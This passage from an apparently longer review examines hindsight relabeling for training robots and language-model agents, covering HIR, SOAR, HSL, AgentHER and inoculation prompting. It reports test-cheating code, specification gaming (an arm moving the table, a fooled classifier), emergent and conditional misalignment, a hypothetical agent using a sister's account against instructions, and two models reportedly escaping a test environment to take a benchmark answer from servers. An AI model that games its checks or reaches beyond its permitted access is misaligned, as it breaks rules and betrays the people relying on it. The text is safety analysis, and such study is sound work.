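HIR beat filtered imitation by about 11 percentage points and PPO by about 33. (The paper gives the gains as 11.2% and 32.6%, but its wording matches them to the wrong methods.) More than half of the lead over filtered imitation came from two tasks in which the model must say who holds which ball after five or seven people have swapped them several times. Filtered imitation did no better than guessing on these tasks, while HIR scored 61% with five people and 43% with seven. A smaller version of the model scored 68% with HIR on the seven-person task, well above the larger model's 43%, so single results may vary a good deal between runs.

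### When changing the question makes the answer right

A wrong answer can also become a right one if the question changes. Whether this is legitimate depends on the task.

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) applies hindsight relabeling to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the paper's system, SOAR, a language model writes a Python program to carry out the rule. Suppose the rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, but the program flips it upside down. SOAR runs the program on the puzzle's input grids and replaces the original output grids with the results. This creates a new puzzle that the program solves correctly. Running the program produces an exact label,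 so no model has to describe what the program did.

The same method works for the number game Countdown. A model asked to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 might write 3 × 7 + 5, which is 26. That expression is a correct solution for a target of 26. A program has to calculate this new target, because if the model wrote "3 × 7 + 5 = 22" and the relabeler copied the stated result, the label would be false.

If a model answers 381 to "What is 17 × 23?", marking that answer as correct would only teach it false arithmetic, because the right answer is 391.

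| Task | Failed output | New label | Is the label true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the grids | A program that flips them upside down | A puzzle with the flipped grids as its outputs | Yes |
| Make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 | 3 × 7 + 5 | Make 26 | Yes |
| What is 17 × 23? | 381 | The same question, with 381 as the answer | No |
| What is 17 × 23? | 381 | Generate a wrong answer | Yes, but it says little |

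In the first two tasks, the output determines which goal is reached, so a different output reaches a different goal. These tasks have an achieved-goal map, like the robot tasks with known positions. In the multiplication task, the question alone determines the correct answer.

Even exact labels are not always useful. Pourcel and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 50 programs per puzzle for training. The table shows the share of 400 training puzzles that a 14-billion-parameter model solved when it could write 3,000 programs for each.

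| Programs used for training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only, no relabeling | 34.7% |
| Random programs, relabeled | 32.4% |
| The 50 best programs, relabeled | 34.3% |
| The 25 best and 25 worst programs, relabeled | 36.5% |

Relabeled random programs helped less than correct programs alone. A likely reason is that many wrong programs define puzzles that nobody would set. For example, a program that always returns a blank grid correctly solves a puzzle whose answer is always a blank grid, but that puzzle is pointless. The best mixture beat correct programs alone by only about seven puzzles.

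Exact relabeling also needs no answer key, so SOAR could continue training on the test puzzles without seeing their solutions. Over all rounds of training, the smallest model's score on the test puzzles rose from 14% to 36%, and five models together reached 52%. Relabeling accounts for only part of this improvement, because SOAR also trained the models to repair wrong programs, using only successful repairs.

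### Listing everything an agent achieved

Many language models now work as agents that take a series of actions, such as clicking through a website. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), a method designed to use everything such an agent achieves in one attempt, including things nobody asked for.

Its main test was ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In one example, the instruction is to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, and the agent puts a mug in the fridge. HSL handles the attempt as follows:

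1. A larger language model reads the whole record and lists every goal the agent achieved, if any. Its prompt describes the six kinds of goal that exist in ALFWorld.
2. For each goal, HSL cuts off the record at the step where the agent achieved it.
3. The larger model marks each remaining action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
4. The agent trains on the result by imitation, but only the relevant actions count towards the loss. The irrelevant ones stay in the text as context.

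Step 4, called masking, keeps the agent from copying its detours. HSL also samples some examples more often than others. An example with T actions, of which n are relevant, gets the weight

(n/T)^0.8 × n.

The first factor favors direct routes and the second favors longer tasks. An example with five actions, all relevant, has a weight of 5. If the agent took 20 actions and only five were relevant, the weight is 1.6. With ten relevant actions out of 20, it is 5.7. Without these weights, easy goals would dominate training, since agents achieve them by accident most often.

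HSL supplements human-made demonstrations with relabeled attempts. In ALFWorld, demonstrations account for 70% of the training loss and relabeled attempts for 30%. The agent was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the relabeler had 70 billion. The table shows success rates in rooms the agent had not seen in training.

| Training | 800 demonstrations | All demonstrations (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|
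| Demonstrations only | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| With HSL | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| HSL without weights | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| HSL without masking irrelevant actions | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| HSL with only the final goal of failed attempts | 67.9% | 70.2% |

HSL with less than a quarter of the demonstrations did better than ordinary fine-tuning with the full set. Li and colleagues also combined HSL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor good responses over bad ones. The combination reached 92.5% with 800 demonstrations, while DPO alone reached 82.8% with the full set.

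Masking mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. Without it, HSL added only three points to the 55.2%, probably because a weak agent often wanders back and forth and learns to repeat that behavior.

Surprisingly, the last row shows that relabeling only failures, as most earlier methods do, was worse than no relabeling once the agent had all the demonstrations. Li and colleagues explain that a better agent fails less often and so produces fewer examples, but that accounts only for a small gain, not a loss. Perhaps the few remaining failures are also unusually poor examples. Most of the benefit here came from goals that agents achieved along the way, including during successful attempts.

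The gains were smaller on tasks where an attempt has fewer possible outcomes. HSL raised the success rate from 70% to 75% on a crafting task based on Minecraft. In a simulated online shop, where each attempt ends with a single purchase, it raised the score from 64 to 67 out of 100.

The 70-billion-parameter relabeler was much better at describing attempts than at making them. When it tried the ALFWorld tasks itself, it succeeded 21% of the time in unfamiliar rooms, but 180 of the 200 labels that Li and colleagues checked were correct. In one of the wrong labels, the agent had cooled a tomato using the fridge, and the relabeler wrote that it had also put the tomato inside. Relabeling was the slowest part of training, taking about 62 of the 98 seconds in each step.

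Examining an object under a lamp, which the agent rarely does by chance, made up less than 5% of the relabeled examples. With 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded at this only 55% of the time, its lowest rate for any kind of goal.

Li and colleagues support HSL with an upper bound on how far the agent's behavior is from optimal. One term in the bound is the average distance between the relabeled examples and optimal behavior, multiplied by 2(T − 1), where T is the maximum number of steps in an attempt. ALFWorld attempts can last 40 steps, so the factor is 78. An average distance of 0.013, on a scale from 0 to 1, then makes the bound exceed its highest meaningful value. Like the GCSL bounds, it shows which quantities matter but guarantees little in practice.

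### Checking the new instruction with a second model

In the household tasks, the relabeler only has to choose from a short list of goal types. On real websites, the possible goals are open-ended. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, describes a method for this setting that works on a fixed collection of failed attempts, in four stages:

1. A failure detector classifies the mistake and discards attempts with serious flaws, such as invented observations, or with nothing useful in them.
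2. An extractor lists what the agent found or did, using only facts in the record.
3. One language model writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy, and a model from a different company checks it against the record. Each states its confidence, and both have to reach a threshold. The first model gets up to three tries.
4. A program converts the accepted examples into training data.

The last stage produces ordinary imitation examples and preference pairs for DPO. DPO normally compares two responses to the same request, but these pairs keep the response the same and change the request, so the model learns that the attempt fits the new goal better than the original goal. The pairs also keep the information that the attempt failed its original goal.

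Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks there. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters. "Bad labels" is the share of accepted labels that human annotators judged invalid.

| Training data | Success rate | Bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 17.8% | – |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% | – |
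| Failures with random goals | 20.4% | – |
| AgentHER without the confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
| AgentHER without preference pairs | 24.0% | 2.9% |
| AgentHER with one judge | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Across four models, AgentHER outperformed training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points on WebArena and by 7.6 to 11.4 on ToolBench, where agents call online services. It also beat the strongest competing method, which extracts reusable workflows from successful attempts, by 3.0 to 6.2 points. Relabeling all 3,000 failures cost about $3.

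The second judge seems less important than its prominence in the paper suggests. It raised the success rate by 0.8 points. Bad labels fell from 5.9% (about 10 of 169 sampled) to 2.9% (about 4 of 137), a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm also has a gap, because if no label passes both judges, it can fall back on one that the first judge rated slightly below the threshold and the second never checked.

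It is also odd that failures with random goals led to a higher success rate than successes alone. So some of AgentHER's gain may come from extra practice with websites rather than accurate labels, although the further six points seem to depend on the labels.

One of Ding's examples shows how both judges can miss a false label. A user asks for all their open issues on a software project that have had no updates in the last 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues and filters them down to 8 with recent updates. It then reports that there are 8 open issues and that none are out of date. The new request asks for all the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accept it with high confidence because the record contains all 11, even though the agent reported only 8.

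But the agent reported only 8 issues to the user. A model trained on this example learns to leave out three issues when asked for all of them. Those three appear to be exactly the ones the user originally wanted, so the agent had the right issues but reported the others instead.

The mistake resembles the false answer key for 17 × 23. The request "List all my open issues" has one right answer, which the agent's actions can't change, so the judge has to check what the agent told the user. If the request is to put a mug in the fridge, the judge can check the state of the kitchen instead.

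### Requesting the bad behavior in training

HIR trains a model to give wrong answers under one instruction and relies on it to give right answers under another. Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how reliably the model limits wrong answers to the instruction that calls for them. Inoculation prompting provides better evidence on this. It rewrites training instructions to request a flaw found in the training data, with the aim of keeping the model from showing that flaw when it isn't requested.

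Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on programming solutions that cheat by returning the one value a visible test expects. Each problem included an added instruction to write code that passes only that test and fails on other inputs. When tested without this instruction, the model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary instructions. With two of the four wordings they tried, it also did better than before training, although all its training solutions cheated. It may have learned Python and the answer format from these solutions without learning to cheat.

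They found similar benefits in three other settings: a false link between mentions of ambiance and high ratings in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in math, and hostile replies in online debates. Unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English, helped much less.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simpler test that the method can separate two traits. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without writing in all capitals.

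Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction that already accounts for a trait makes the training data less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's behavior across all contexts. The instruction has to explain the behavior in the example, which fits the robot experiment where mismatched instructions removed the benefit of relabeling.

The added instruction seems to limit only the trait it describes. Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, becomes hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data nearly removed the broader problem. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, possibly because it mentioned malice but not code.

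### Choosing the wording

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the mathematics test, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond".

They recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the flaw. In four tests, how strongly an instruction produced the flaw correlated with its later benefit at 0.57 to 0.90. The method did not help in a fifth test, because the model had not been trained to follow instructions and none of the wordings made it cheat. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to be harmful often failed to produce harmful behavior, perhaps because safety training made the models refuse. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the other wordings tried.

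In these experiments, the bad examples came from a fixed dataset. Wichers and colleagues also sketch a version for reinforcement learning, which researchers call recontextualization. The model responds to an ordinary instruction, and the training step then pairs its response with an instruction that requests the flaw. HIR had already done much the same with wrong answers in 2023, but only after a program had confirmed that they were wrong. Recontextualization doesn't require checking each response, so it is useful when the designer has no reliable test for the flaw.

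### When the behavior comes back

Some prompts can still trigger the bad behavior after inoculation. Tan and colleagues found that their models became broadly misaligned again when a test-time instruction mentioned writing insecure code, even though the instruction did not ask for malice and none like it had appeared in training.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that inoculated models can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave as broadly as before when the instruction resembles the one from training. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when the exact training instruction was restored, but only 3.1% of the time if the training data included written reasoning. The reasoning may itself help explain the bad behavior, which may partly account for a better result that the paper cites, a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production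 training.

One precaution is to tie the behavior to a made-up word that no user would type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested this with an invented marker for a "quarantine" setting. Every test instruction that contained the marker increased misalignment. Instructions that negated the marker or replaced it with ordinary English synonyms often did too, although the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

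The result for negated instructions suggests that a model trained with HIR could give the wrong kind of answer when a request contains a negation, because HIR's two instructions differ by a single word. For example, a user who writes "make sure you don't give me a wrong answer" wants a correct answer, but the request resembles the instruction to give a wrong one.

Researchers have proposed two remedies. The first is to label each example according to what it shows. Adding an instruction that requests bad behavior to a whole dataset mislabels the examples that contain none. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples with the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral instructions, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behavior and direct negations. According to the paper, this narrows the range of instructions that bring the trait back.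 Like HIR, the method depends on knowing which examples are bad.

The second remedy is to train against the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes an inoculated model, records its answers without the instruction, and trains it to give the same answers when the instruction is present. This suits a flaw that nobody should be able to request, but it would not suit ordinary hindsight relabeling, where the model should act differently when the instruction changes. The paper's tests cover the exact training instruction, paraphrases of it, generic instructions, and indirect requests to play a certain character. A designer who trains on relabeled failures could run the same checks, because testing only the usual instruction would miss a behavior that a slightly different one brings back.

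## When does the new label keep what the designer wanted?

The strongest defense of relabeling is that it teaches a policy how to reach states, while the designer still chooses which states to ask for. If a robot has learned to put a mug on the counter, the designer doesn't have to ask for that, and much of the skill carries over to putting the mug on the shelf, where the designer wanted it. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, a post that explains HER, an agent that keeps learning from substituted goals will eventually be able to reach arbitrary goals, "including the goals that we really want to achieve".

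The defense works well for the simulated arm that pushes a box. According to Farama's *Push*, the current documentation of this task, each target is within 15 cm of the gripper's starting position along each axis of the table. If the box ends up anywhere in that square, the designer could well have asked for that position. The arm can't damage anything else on the table, because nothing else is there, and each push is useful practice for other targets.

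In a kitchen, however, the designer chooses only the mug's destination. The policy learns the route from its training data, and the route may be unacceptable even if the label gives the correct destination.

### What the defense assumes

The success test has to measure what the designer cares about. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list from the AI company DeepMind, collects cases in which a system met its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. In one, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. The success test was a classifier, a network trained to recognize images of the finished task. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier report success with a probability of 1.0, without solving the task. Relabeling can't repair a test like this and would apply it to every new goal.

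The achieved-goal map must include everything that matters. In the pushing task, the policy receives 25 numbers, three of which describe the box's rotation, but the achieved goal contains only the box's three position coordinates. This is fine for a box. If the object were a full mug, an attempt that left it lying on its side would get the same label as one that left it upright.

An agent can neglect details even when the goal includes them. In one test from *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, the agent had to reach a position and stop there. With the contrastive method, it reached the position but tended to neglect the velocity, because position was the easiest way to distinguish states from different attempts.

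The way the robot reaches the goal also has to be acceptable. A robot can break a glass while moving a mug to the counter, and a test that checks only where the mug ended up will still count the attempt as a success.

The new goal should be one that somebody would ask for. HER apparently didn't meet this condition in Davchev and colleagues' cable-alignment task, where the agent practiced irrelevant goals. But goals that nobody set can still be useful. When Ding sorted web tasks into 18 types, AgentHER's relabeled goals covered 14 of them, while the successful attempts covered 11. The additional types included comparing prices within a range, which a user might plausibly want.

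Finally, skill at the new goal has to help with the original one. If the original goal is to put a mug on a shelf, learning to carry it to the counter helps because both tasks require the same grip. Learning to nudge it along the counter does not teach that grip. Similarly, in the 2017 pick-and-place task, sliding a box around the table did not teach the arm to lift it. A designer can test this by training with and without the relabeled copies and comparing success on the original goals.

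A goal nobody wants, or a skill that doesn't transfer, mostly wastes training time. A faulty test, an incomplete map or an unacceptable route is more serious because it can affect how the robot carries out requests people do make.

### The mug and the broken glass

Suppose the designer asks a robot to put a mug on the shelf. The robot picks it up, knocks a glass to the floor with its elbow, and sets the mug down on the counter. The new label, "mug on the counter", correctly describes where the mug ended up. But the recording now counts as a correct demonstration of putting a mug on the counter, even though the robot broke a glass while doing it.

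With HER, the reward doesn't depend on whether the glass breaks. Suppose the route through the glass takes 8 steps and the route around it takes 12. The reward is −1 for every step except the one on which the mug arrives, so without discounting the short route is worth −7 and the long one −11. The robot will learn to break the glass because this saves four steps. If the glass stood somewhere else, the robot would have no reason to touch it.

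An imitation learner copies the breakage even if the breakage saves nothing. If the robot has put the mug on the counter 100 times from the same starting position and broken a glass in 20 of those attempts, a perfect imitator that samples from the recorded actions will break one about a fifth of the time. Rewriting the instruction doesn't help an imitator, because "put the mug on the counter" doesn't mark the breakage as a mistake.

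The robot may also knock over glasses on its way to the shelf, even if nobody ever asks for the counter, because both routes begin with the same movements and the same network controls them. The defense of relabeling relies on behavior learned for one goal transferring to others, and that behavior can include bad habits.

The success test already had this gap before relabeling. If the robot had broken the glass and then put the mug on the shelf, the original test would have counted that as a perfect success. But relabeling increases the number of attempts that count as successes. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts reach the shelf, and a fifth of all attempts break a glass. A designer who keeps only the successes has five recordings, about one of them with a broken glass, and can easily watch them all. After relabeling, all 100 attempts are demonstrations of some goal, and about 20 of them include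 a broken glass.

Suppose the original request was "put the mug on the shelf without breaking anything", and the robot puts the mug on the shelf but breaks a glass. The robot has failed this request. A relabeler that shortens the request to "put the mug on the shelf" turns the failure into a success by deleting the one condition the robot violated. In this case, the error comes from relabeling, since the original label was right.

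### Four ways to deal with the damage

The designer can add the damage to the goal. The attempt then gets the label "mug on the counter, one glass broken", and people later ask for "mug on the counter, no glass broken". This keeps all the data, but the designer has to foresee the kind of damage, and each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible goals. With ten conditions, each mug position has 1,024 versions, and the robot needs practice with the one people want. Users can also request a broken glass. If the labels are sentences, the relabeler has to mention the damage every time, because any breakage it leaves out becomes part of what the ordinary instruction means.

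Rejecting the whole attempt is the simplest remedy, but it throws away a good example of gripping a mug. It would probably also remove more of the attempts at crowded counters, where more glasses break, so the remaining data would contain little practice in the places where the robot needs it most.

A third option is to cut out the offending steps. Suppose the attempt passes through 40 states, and the arm hits the glass during the four actions between the 15th and 19th states. Relabeling pairs each state with every later one, which gives 780 training examples. The table shows how many remain after the cut.

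| Treatment | Examples left |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 780 |
| Do not imitate the four harmful actions | 686 |
| Also drop every goal that lies beyond the start of the harm, for states before it | 336 |
| Reject the attempt | 0 |

Leaving out only the four harmful actions removes little data, but the robot would still learn from 350 of the remaining examples to approach the glass on the way to a later goal. Dropping those as well removes more than half of the data, including every example that leads from the start of the attempt to the counter. Someone also has to decide where the mistake began. If the arm was already moving too fast at the tenth state, cutting at the 15th is too late.

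The fourth option is a separate penalty for breaking a glass, which applies whatever the relabeled goal is. In the mug example, the penalty has to be greater than 4 to make the longer route worthwhile. If the short route breaks the glass a tenth of the time, the penalty has to be greater than 40. The designer is therefore choosing how many steps a broken glass is worth, and the robot will still break one if that saves enough steps.

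A large penalty can also discourage the robot from trying anything. Early in training, an attempt at the shelf fails whatever the robot does, so the robot loses 50 points over 50 steps. Moving adds the risk of a penalty, which the robot can avoid by standing still. In the 2017 experiments with distance-based rewards, some agents similarly learned not to touch the box.

For HER, a penalty seems the best default, because the algorithm can weigh one route against another. Pure imitation has no reward to subtract a penalty from. With imitation, rejecting the whole attempt is safer than cutting it, unless someone can identify when the mistake began. All four remedies require a record of the glass. The 25 numbers in the pushing task describe only the gripper and the box, so they would not show that a glass had broken.

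### The arm that moved the table

DeepMind's list also contains a case that involves HER directly. A robotic arm was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table, and it succeeded by moving the table.

The list attributes this case to Chopra (2018), who reported it on GitHub as an issue with FetchPush-v0, an early version of the pushing task that Plappert and colleagues had released that year. Chopra filed the report with the project that maintained the simulated tasks, which suggests that the problem was in the task rather than in an implementation of HER.

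Moving the table works because of how the task defines success. According to Farama, the target and the achieved goal are both positions in global coordinates, which are measured from a fixed point in the room. An attempt succeeds if the block is within 5 cm of the target, regardless of where the table is. If the target is 10 cm to the right of the block and the arm pushes the table 10 cm to the right, the block moves with it and ends up on target.

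This attempt passes the original test, so an algorithm that never used HER would earn the same reward for moving the table, if it discovered how. The fault therefore lies with the success test and with a simulation that let the arm move the table.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reach the same conclusion about such cases in general. They blame a poor specification of the task, in which they include the training environment, rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. In their view, a simulator bug matters mainly because it exposes a false assumption. Here, the designer presumably assumed that the table would stay in place.

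But HER probably made the trick easier to find. Suppose the arm bumps the table and the block moves 6 cm with it, missing the target. The attempt fails under the original goal, but relabeling makes it a successful example of moving the block 6 cm. A few more such examples would show the agent that the block moves as far as the table does. In the 2017 experiments, DDPG without HER never learned to push the box, so it might not have learned to move the table either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can find an unintended solution that a worse one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

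The designer could anchor the table to the floor of the simulation, or measure the block's position relative to the table. With the second change, if the arm shoved the table by 10 cm, relabeling would record only that the block stayed in the same place on the table. But an arm that shoved the table and also pushed the block 10 cm across it would still pass the test. If the table must not move, the designer has to include that in the test or the simulation.

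### Relabeling an attempt that broke a rule

AgentHER rates the severity of an agent's mistake before it relabels the attempt. It discards attempts with major errors, such as "catastrophic tool misuse". But it counts constraint violations as minor errors, so it relabels those attempts and gives them a weight between 0.3 and 1.

This rule affects a large part of the data. Constraint violations made up 30.7% of the failures on WebArena (about 920 of 3,000) and 17.6% of those on ToolBench. They were also among the most useful failures. Ding reports gains of 9.6 percentage points on WebArena and 11.0 on ToolBench for this type, and explains that these attempts contain many correct observations that don't fit the original goal.

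That description fits Ding's opening example well. An agent compares seven suppliers and identifies one just above a price cap. It compared them correctly, and nothing it did would be objectionable if the cap had been slightly higher. The cap applied to the result, and another user might reasonably set a different one.

A constraint can also forbid a way of getting the result. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when a package will arrive, but not to use their sister's account. The agent finds the sister's saved password, logs in and reports the right date. The natural new request is "Find out when the package will arrive". The attempt fulfills this request, but a model trained on this example learns that logging in to someone else's account is a normal way to look up a delivery.

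The table compares the supplier example with some invented ones.

| Original request | What the agent did | New request | Are the actions acceptable under the new request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a supplier below the price cap | Found one just above it | Find a supplier below a slightly higher cap | Yes |
| Close all duplicate issues except Maria's | Closed all of them | Close all duplicate issues | Yes, if the user has authority over Maria's |
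| Find the delivery date without using my sister's account | Found it in her account | Find the delivery date | No |
| Find the delivery date without using my sister's account | Found it in her account | Find the delivery date in my sister's account | Only if she has agreed |

The second row shows that an attempt that broke a prohibition can sometimes be kept. The user who wanted Maria's issues left alone could have decided otherwise, and the new request makes that other decision explicit. But the user has no right to give up the sister's privacy. The third row is worse than the fourth because its new request doesn't mention the forbidden act, so the model learns to do it without being asked.

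AgentHER's criteria do not separate these cases. The two judges check that the attempt achieves the new goal. The relabeler also has to write a natural request of similar complexity that doesn't refer to the original one, so it can easily drop a prohibition without any sign that one existed. No criterion covers whether the agent was allowed to do what it did, though a judge might object to the login anyway.

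The severity rating doesn't solve this problem either. In the rule-based version of the failure detector, the severity score is 0.3 plus 0.1 for each matching keyword, up to 1. Counting keywords can't distinguish a missed price cap from a privacy violation.

AgentHER's preference pairs mark the attempt as a worse fit for the original request than for the new one, so the model may learn not to use the sister's account when a user explicitly forbids it. But most users wouldn't think to forbid it, and the pair may even harm them by teaching the model that using the account is fine unless someone forbids it.

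A simple addition would be to ask a judge whether the same actions would have been acceptable if someone had made the new request at the start. Ding estimates that the second judge added $1.20 for 3,000 attempts, so this question should also be cheap. The judge would need to see the original request, because it contains the prohibition. Ding measured how often the trained models completed their tasks, so the reported gains don't show whether the models also became more likely to break rules.

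### Outcomes that nobody should request

Some outcomes should not become goals. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to get the solution to a benchmark task. A relabeler could truthfully describe this as a successful attempt to take a file from the company's servers without permission. Training on that example would make a model better at breaking into servers when someone asks it to.

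The designer may not be the only one who chooses goals, so it isn't enough to defend relabeling by saying that the designer will never make such a request. Once a model is available to the public, its users choose them. Agents that plan ahead, like those that Zhao and colleagues studied, also set intermediate goals for themselves. If a glass blocks the way to the shelf, a robot might choose "glass on the floor" as a useful intermediate goal, and if it has practiced that goal, it will be able to carry it out.

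An agent can also pursue the wrong goal after being given the right one, which is called goal misgeneralization. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this can happen even when the training reward is correct. If it does, an agent that is good at reaching harmful outcomes can do more damage than one that never learned to reach them. Another risk, in language models, is that behavior trained under one instruction also appears under others.

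Competence at reaching a bad outcome can be dangerous in itself, but the danger varies a great deal. A label for dropping a glass or spilling water adds almost no danger, because dropping a glass takes no skill and a robot that can pour water from a mug can already spill it. But breaking into a server takes a long sequence of correct steps, and a model trained on a recording of those steps learns something it might not have worked out again.

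A designer who allows only goals that people are sure to request may slow down training. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that HER learned faster with varied targets than with a single one. It makes more sense to exclude goals that would cause serious harm and that the agent would otherwise find hard to reach. There may be no such goals for a simulated arm with a box, but there are many for a language model with internet access. In that case, the designer should check for them before relabeling, because relabeling involves finding a description under which the attempt counts as a success.

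The designer can exclude a harmful goal without discarding the whole attempt. If a model read some documentation correctly before it broke into a server, the reading can still serve as an example of finding information. But the example has to end before the model started preparing the break-in, and that point may be as hard to locate as the moment when the robot's arm began to move too fast.

### What a discarded failure could have taught

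Discarding harmful attempts also removes information about how to avoid harm. If the designer deletes every attempt in which a glass broke, the learner has no record of what happens when the arm moves through the spot where a glass stands. Its network will probably generalize from empty parts of the counter, where the direct route is fastest, and estimate −7 for the route through the glass and −11 for the route around it. The robot then takes the short route and breaks a glass, and the designer deletes that recording too. If the designer keeps the recording and adds a penalty of 20, the estimate for the short route falls to −27, and the robot learns to go around.

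For a value-based method such as HER, it is therefore better to keep the attempt and penalize the damage under both the original and the relabeled goal. An imitation learner has more trouble using a bad example. Ding tested adding a note to the start of each failed attempt to mark it as a failure. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 14.5% of the WebArena tasks, only slightly more than the 13.9% without the note and less than the 17.8% when it trained only on successes.

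Using DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, did better, reaching 21.0%. Failures can evidently be useful when the training method treats them as negative examples. But this method needs at least one success at each task, which an agent that always fails can't provide. These scores measure completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about avoiding damage.

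Harmful attempts can also improve the success test. The classifier counted the failure of the robot with the green object as a success because its training data included no failures of that kind. Training it on recordings of the robot's peculiar arm movements, labeled as failures, could have prevented the error. Similarly, a designer who keeps the broken-glass recordings away from an imitation learner can still use them to train a detector for broken glass.
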